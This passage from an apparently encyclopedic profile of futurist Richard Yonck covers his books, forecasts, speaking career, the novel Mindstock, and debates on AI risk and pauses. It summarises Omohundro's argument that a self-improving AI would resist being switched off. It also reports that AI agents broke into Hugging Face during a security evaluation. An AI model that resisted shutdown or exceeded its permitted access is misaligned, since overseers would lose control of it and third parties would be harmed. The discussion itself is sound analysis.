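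The physics doesn't support this, because the waste heat from computers already satisfies the second law and doesn't affect whether people learn to subtract. The worry about skills is reasonable without the physics. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found that people who had used satellite navigation more showed a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, though they retested only 13 people. Yonck's term "co-evolution" means that both sides change, but doesn't specify whether the change is good for people.

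The closest partnership would be through a brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer. Yonck was cautious about these in 2022. He expected people to use them before long for fairly simple commands, such as searching the internet, and to receive the results through smart glasses, contact lenses or hearing implants. He told Hawkins that a highly integrated two-way link might take centuries, because brains differ and nobody yet understood how they encode memories.

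Devices that read brain signals soon went beyond simple commands. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of ordinary conversation. Putting knowledge into a brain is a different problem, so Yonck's doubts about it still apply.

Yonck doubts that anyone will download a language or a library, mainly because the brain takes in information slowly. He said that language "consistently tops out at about 41 bytes per second", and that some studies put it at 50 or 60. He seems to have confused bytes with bits. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues analysed recordings of 170 people reading aloud in 17 languages. They found that languages with faster speech pack less information into each syllable, so they all convey about 39 bits a second. A byte is eight bits, so Yonck's figure is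 more than eight times too high. It implies that an hour of speech carries nearly 150 kilobytes of information, when the rate Coupé's team found gives about 18.

The correction narrows the bottleneck, which strengthens his argument. But Coupé and colleagues measured ordinary speech, and people may be able to take in language faster than that. Many follow podcasts comfortably at one and a half times normal speed.

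### A small response

*Future Minds* received few substantial reviews and much less attention than *Heart of the Machine*. *Library Journal*'s reviewer thought it might interest futurists, science fiction readers and teachers looking for material for class discussion, but objected that Yonck does not adequately address the possibility that AI will preserve or worsen existing social problems. Robbins's essay is longer, but he uses the book mainly as a starting point for his own argument.

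Most of the other comment comes from ordinary readers. Goodreads' *Future Minds* page has 98 ratings, averaging about 3.8 out of 5, and only 14 written reviews. A fellow futurist praised the research and wanted a streaming service to turn the book into a series. The sharpest critic liked the chapters on the early universe but called the book "a religious text" that treats superintelligence as fate and barely considers the politics or economics. That criticism is too strong for Yonck's treatment of AI risk, because he did not think people could leave it to fate.

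### AI risk and the cost of opting out

In the book, Yonck rejects the idea that an off switch would be enough to control a superintelligence. He writes that people who propose one "completely misunderstand and underestimate the nature of the threat". He draws on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued that a self-improving AI would tend to develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity, whatever its purpose. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it has no fear of death.

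Yonck's remedy is to align AI with human values as closely as possible, under the guidance of people who have augmented their own intelligence. Robbins asks whose values these would be, and who could afford the augmentation. If augmentation means a deep link between brain and computer, Yonck himself estimates that it is perhaps centuries away, so it could arrive long after the superintelligence it is supposed to guide. Simpler aids might arrive in time, but people would then be using AI to help them supervise AI, and would need to trust the AI that helps them.

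Yonck explained more fully to Hawkins why people should develop advanced AI despite the danger. He said that once the knowledge, infrastructure and economics for a technology are in place, somebody will almost surely build it. Several people arrived independently at calculus, the light bulb and television. He argued that developers who opt out therefore fall behind those who carry on, while those who start early can build in safeguards, and that it is better for development to happen "in the light rather than in the shadows". He accepted that AGI might make many such precautions useless because, unlike a bomb, it could have motives of its own. He said AI would have to fit human values better as it became more capable, and again suggested that something like emotion might help it assign value.

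Advocates of a coordinated pause reply that Yonck considers only a developer who stops alone, and that none of the leading developers would fall behind if they all stopped together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter in which it asked every laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree, but the laboratories did not pause.

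The reply also exposes a weakness in Yonck's reasoning. Being first is valuable only if the developer's safeguards work, and he concedes that with AGI they may not. If nobody can control the system, the first developer loses along with everyone else.

Repeated invention shows that one inventor's refusal rarely stops a technology, but not whether a joint refusal could. No laboratory is known to have produced a cloned human, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018. The record on biological weapons is less encouraging. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then ran a huge secret programme, which the treaty had no inspectors to find. Supporters of an AI agreement point out that training the most advanced models takes vast numbers of specialised chips from very few manufacturers, so inspectors could count the chips. Counting would work less well if developers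 learned to train the same models with fewer chips.

Yonck gave a good example of cooperation elsewhere in the interview. He credited regulation and international treaties with the recovery of the ozone layer, which had been damaged by CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. He was early in calling it recovered, since scientists expect the hole over Antarctica to last until about the 2060s. But the 1987 Montreal Protocol did reduce the incentive to stay out, partly by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. An AI treaty would be harder to reach because manufacturers could find substitutes for CFCs, which gave no country a military advantage. Yonck's point that a lone developer gains little by stopping is as much a reason to seek an agreement as to race.

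### Misuse by people and action by machines

Yonck told Hawkins that, for the time being, "we have far more to fear from how some people will misuse AI" than from how AI might one day act. He was judging from the assistants of early 2022, saying that Alexa and Siri still lacked the intelligence of a four-year-old. The description was fair for those products but already a poor guide to the best language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

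The comparison also depends on the test. In 2013 researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago gave an AI system the verbal part of an IQ test for young children. It scored like an average four-year-old but did badly on "why" questions. By late 2026, models could complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and one had disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Physical tasks were harder. Artificial Analysis found in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) that the best language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with a simulated robot.

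Events in 2026 supported Yonck's fear of misuse. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen.

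But AI had also begun to do harm nobody had asked it to do. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The independent evaluator METR described the break-in the following month.

Yonck's ranking still holds by number of attacks. It is a less reliable guide to which danger deserves more preparation, because defenders have had decades of practice at stopping criminals who misuse computers but little practice at stopping agents that choose their own targets.

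## Columns, talks and the novel Mindstock, 2017 to 2026

Alongside his books, Yonck wrote for news sites, spoke at conferences and advised organisations. GeekWire's *Articles by Richard Yonck* and a similar author page at Salon show that he wrote for both sites. According to his author notes and agencies, he also wrote for the business magazine Fast Company, which the agencies list as a client as well. He contributed to *After Shock* (2020), a collection in which futurists looked back on fifty years of Toffler's *Future Shock*.

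### Journalism and forecasts

GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, from late 2021, is probably Yonck's. It is written in the first person, is about the field he covered for the site, and uses one of his frequent terms, "hybrid intelligence", for the mixing of human and machine judgment. It describes Delphi, a program that researchers at Seattle's Allen Institute for AI built to predict what people would think of everyday behaviour. They trained it on 1.7 million examples of such judgments. Delphi labelled ignoring a phone call from your boss "bad", but justifiable if you were in a meeting.

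Delphi's answers matched people's judgments 92.1 per cent of the time in the laboratory and a little over 80 per cent outside it. Yonck thought this a significant accomplishment and expected Delphi to improve. But an average is a poor guide to safety, because some mistakes matter far more than others. Delphi labelled genocide wrong, but labelled it acceptable when users added "if it makes everybody happy". The researchers added filters in response.

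In *Future Minds*, Yonck had wanted to align AI with human values, and Robbins had asked whose values. Delphi's answers leaned towards the views of American lay workers, and its makers hoped eventually to adapt them to different cultures. That might make Delphi better at describing what each group approves of, but an AI would still need a way to decide what to do when two groups disagree.

In December 2021, in the podcast episode *Futurist Richard Yonck*, Yonck told the host, Nick VinZant, that he imagined digital stand-ins that would know their owners' preferences, book their flights and even take their place in an interview. He expected to see a lot of this at work within a decade. Flight booking came sooner, in January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser to fill in forms and make reservations.

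Yonck said that "true" autonomous vehicles would probably not arrive until 2030 or later, although the technology had reached level four on the car industry's scale. A level-four car needs no human ready to take over but works only in certain places or conditions, while a level-five car could drive anywhere. Waymo had been carrying passengers around Phoenix suburbs with nobody at the wheel since 2020, and by 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Yonck's forecast may still prove right if he meant level five, but if he meant driverless taxis, they were already operating when he made it.

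Yonck put AGI "many, many decades away", which was not unusual then. In surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Yonck admitted to VinZant that he had once expected AI to understand context sooner than it did. He now expected common sense and learning from a single example to advance over the next decade or two. He seems to have overcorrected for his earlier optimism, since ChatGPT appeared eleven months later and OpenAI had already shown in 2020 that GPT-3 could pick up some tasks from one or a few examples.

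He was right about one weakness of neural networks, the layered systems behind most modern AI. If engineers train a network on chess and then on draughts alone, the later training overwrites the connection strengths it used to play chess. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers of large models reduce it by mixing many subjects in training, so one model can play both games, but nobody has fully solved the problem.

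He also showed better judgment about flying cars than he had about asteroid mines. He told VinZant that engineers can build almost anything physics allows, but that what happens next usually depends on economics. He doubted that insurers would accept the risk of flying cars, since a minor collision that would dent a bumper on the road would drop both vehicles on a city if it happened in the air.

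### Keynotes, clients and fees

Midwest Speakers Bureau advertises Yonck at an estimated $10,000 to $15,000 a talk. His subjects include jobs, health care in 2045, emotion AI and how organisations can prepare for shocks like the 2020 pandemic. In its outline of his ChatGPT talk, the bureau promises faster research and new tools for artists. It also warns that AI's fabrications may spread through billions of searches and that workers may end up training their replacements.

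A newer talk, "Keeping the Future Human", is gloomier. According to the booking site eSpeakers, it describes a world entering "new and dangerous territory", where AI agents hire people, social media companies sell users' attention and chatbots give easy answers that weaken people's abilities.

Good evidence supports both the worry about easy answers and a remedy. In a study of nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of them an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. Those students did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than classmates who had no chatbot, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that no one could use it for. Other students used a version that gave hints designed by teachers. They did even better on the practice problems and no worse in the exam than classmates who had no chatbot.

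Independent pages confirm several of Yonck's appearances. *Yonck* (Tachibana, 2017), a notice for the Northwest Science Writers Association, announced his talk at Town Hall Seattle on the day *Heart of the Machine* came out. GeekWire published photographs of him there and at that year's South by Southwest, the technology and arts festival in Austin. Hawaii Business magazine's conference page lists him as the opening speaker in July 2022. OEB, an education technology conference in Berlin, has a speaker page for him that mentions *Mindstock* as published, so the page dates from September 2025 or later.

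The evidence for Yonck's other engagements comes from agencies. eSpeakers quotes Affectiva's marketing director praising Yonck's part in an ethics panel at Affectiva's first Emotion AI Summit, at the MIT Media Lab. Another agency quotes two employees of the United Nations Development Programme in Vietnam thanking him.

APB, another speakers' agency, lists clients including Microsoft, Amazon, Samsung, Xerox, NATO and the US State Department. "Client" could mean anything from a long project to a single talk. None of the 13 reviews on eSpeakers comes from those six organisations. Five of the reviews have a "verified" label showing the domain of the reviewer's email address. Only three of those domains belong to the organisation named: the New School in New York, the chemicals company Atotech and Washington's state board for community colleges. The review from *The Futurist*'s editor has a Gmail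 address.

Yonck gave some idea of his advice to employers when he spoke to Fisher in early 2026. He said that workers in their forties or fifties can't keep returning to university for degrees that may be obsolete by graduation, so they need to learn new skills while working. He also thought companies that cut a fifth of their staff in a downturn lose knowledge they will need. He recommended hybrid intelligence, in which AI does fast, repetitive work while people check that work and supply intuition, creativity and relationships. That division of labor looks less stable than he suggested, since AI had begun to solve mathematical problems that required new ideas.

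### *Mindstock*

Yonck turned to fiction with *Mindstock*, a 344-page thriller published by Palabras Publishing LLC on 16 September 2025. It is unclear whether Palabras is Yonck's own imprint, because the bookseller's listing does not include the company's owner. He told Fisher that the novel was the first in a planned series of four.

The story takes place decades after a "Data War" of cyberattacks and disinformation destroyed most of the world's records, a loss known as the Great Unknowing. A group called the Consortia has rebuilt society with a new form of AI. According to the publisher's description, nearly all jobs have gone and somebody rewrites the truth every day. Citizens receive a basic income in return for giving hours of their attention to approved programmes, which helps power the AI.

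The Consortia also has a secret source of power. It kidnaps people, fits them with brain implants, sedates them and keeps them in pods, where it can extract their attention far more intensively. It lists them in its inventory as "mindstock" and marks the dead as "Retired". In *The Roundup of Human Kine*, the most detailed review of the novel, Hawkins (2026) reports that more than 100,000 people have passed through the Cambodian facility in 11 years, and that 4,937 remain. If the number of captives stayed at about that level, the average captive lasted little more than six months.

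Robyn Sheridan, who investigates whether images and records are genuine, takes on the case of a missing young woman called Chloe. An AI named D2 is also looking for her. The artist Darius Tourner trained D2 on 500 hours of their conversations, and it has carried on his work since a speeding car killed him. D2 discovers that its most advanced abilities depend on the captives. It decides to give up those abilities, although it will probably cease to exist, and Chloe offers it the implant in her skull as a new home. The novel ends before readers learn whether this works.

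*Mindstock* returns to Yonck's earlier subjects but treats them more darkly. He had earlier described software that read a car buyer's reactions for a salesman; in the novel, a screen constantly monitors viewers' emotions. A Russian tour guide earns very little sorting disturbing images while a platform reads his eyes. Similar work exists in real life: *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text to make ChatGPT safer. Yonck had discussed the brain-computer interface as a closer partnership between people and machines, but in the novel it is a means of extraction. The villains are human, which is consistent with his 2022 ranking of AI dangers.

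Hawkins admires the book. He likens the captives' pods to today's attention economy, except that the captives did not consent, and thinks fiction let Yonck be candid in a way that forecasting does not. Yonck drew the distinction differently, telling Fisher it would be "irresponsible to speculate to that degree" for a client. Hawkins, who had interviewed Yonck in 2022, spends much of the review on his own concerns, from gene editing to American surveillance. He also twice links *Coma* too closely to Michael Crichton, who directed the film of Robin Cook's novel.

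The weakest part of the premise is the AI's need for captives. AI developers depend on human work, but they can copy a person's writing or labels as often as they like, whereas the Consortia has to keep replacing its captives. The plot makes sense only if living brains can do something that computers cannot, which is close to what Yonck was arguing in his newsletter.

### Brains, bodies and models of the world

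Hawkins summarises Yonck's essay "Neurons Are Not Transistors" as rejecting the idea that brains and silicon chips work in meaningfully similar ways. A transistor in a digital chip acts as a switch, while a neuron receives signals at thousands of connections, and its response also depends on its shape, chemistry and recent activity.

In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues measured the difference by training artificial networks to predict when a detailed simulation of one cell from a rat's cortex would fire. They needed a network five to eight layers deep. The result supports Yonck's title, since it evidently takes a great many switches to match one neuron. It also weakens the conclusion he draws, because a network running on ordinary transistors reproduced the cell's behaviour.

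A brain can compute without being a digital computer. UC San Diego's *Neuron circuits binary neurons* (2022), a set of course notes, describes computing as the function of the nervous system. UC San Diego's *Graphics Week 1* slides call the process "mixed analog and digital". A neuron's voltage varies continuously, as in an analogue device, but once it crosses a threshold the cell sends an all-or-nothing pulse.

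Hawkins says the prediction of a singularity, when AI rapidly outpaces human thought, depends on treating neurons as transistors. Kurzweil's version does rely partly on comparing computers with estimates of the brain's processing power. But a forecaster can measure what AI systems do and how quickly they improve without assuming anything about neurons.

Yonck had a better objection when he spoke to Fisher. He pointed out that we are always at the "knee" of an exponential curve, the point where growth appears to take off suddenly, although people often say that technology has just reached it. If something doubles every year, its graph for the next ten years has the same shape as its graph for the last ten, only 1,024 times taller. The curve therefore can't show that the present is special, though a real threshold could, such as the point at which AI can do AI research without people.

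He told Fisher that large language models would eventually be "a dead end" on the way to superintelligence. He thinks they use statistics to reflect what people have put on the internet, whereas a child learns about objects and other people by moving among them. In an essay on embodied AI, he draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that intelligence comes from a sensing, vulnerable body. In another essay, on large world models, he wants AI to move from copying patterns to predicting what will happen.

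A world model simulates the physical world, or at least a useful approximation of it, as Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) explains. In its simplest form it is a function

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the world now, aₜ is an action and sₜ₊₁ is the predicted next state. Suppose a robot has to move a mug that stands near the edge of a table. It can run f on "push left", "push right" and "lift", feed each prediction back in to see what would follow, and choose the action that leaves the mug unbroken.

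Others share Yonck's interest in world models. The computer scientist Yann LeCun left Meta to work on them and raised more than $1 billion. Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) reports a similar move by Fei-Fei Li. In *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026), the MIT researcher Vincent Sitzmann expects a single model to replace the separate tools robots now use to perceive and act. The funding shows that investors find the idea plausible, but it doesn't show that language models have reached their limit.

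World models also do not necessarily support Yonck's claim about bodies. A system can learn from video how cups fall without having held one. If learning to predict the world this way is enough for intelligence, then intelligence does not require a body.

Language models have also done more than his description allows. One disproved Erdős's conjecture in 2026, and it could not have been reflecting an answer from the internet because nobody had published one. Developers train models by letting them attempt problems, checking the answers and strengthening whatever led to success, so the models do learn from experience, though in a much narrower world than a child's.

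Artificial Analysis's simulated robot test brought the argument closer to the physical world. The best model succeeded in most of its attempts, which few people would have expected of a system that only echoes text. But it failed in 39 of 100, and the simulation left out some of the wear, slipping and faulty sensors of a real robot. Experience in a body may therefore matter more for reliability than for basic competence.

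Yonck also dislikes the term AGI, because he thinks human intelligence isn't general. Bats and dolphins perceive their surroundings through echoes in a way we can barely imagine, and every species has the intelligence its way of life requires. This is a good reason to expect AI to differ from us. But it also makes "human smart" an odd measure of progress, though Yonck used it when he told Fisher that AI was still a long way from that level. An AI could transform research or cause great harm and still be worse than a child at tidying a room.

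### Personhood and the AI companies

By early 2026 Yonck had also written a paper for the academic publisher Springer on whether an AI could become a person. He told Fisher that we cannot directly observe anyone else's experience, and that people readily imagine minds in machines. In the 1960s, users confided in ELIZA, a simple chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT. If nobody can prove that an AI is conscious, Yonck asked, "are we creating our overlords or are we creating slaves?"

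Lawmakers could give an AI limited protection without giving it a vote or leaving it under an owner's complete control. In 2022 Britain gave limited protection to octopuses, crabs and lobsters by extending its animal sentience law to them, after a review found strong evidence, though not proof, that they can feel. Lawmakers would find the evidence harder to judge for an AI, because one trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any.

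Yonck was sceptical of AI company leaders who present their work as the most important in history and themselves as the people who must do it to save the world. He considered this a common form of egotism among inventors. Yet their position resembles his own 2022 argument that careful developers should press ahead because others will build AGI anyway. He did not ask for a pause, a slowdown or a new law in the interview. The closest he had come to a policy was his suggestion to VinZant that developers assess a technology's likely effects early in its design. His example was the car, whose inventors did not foresee how much of every city would become parking.
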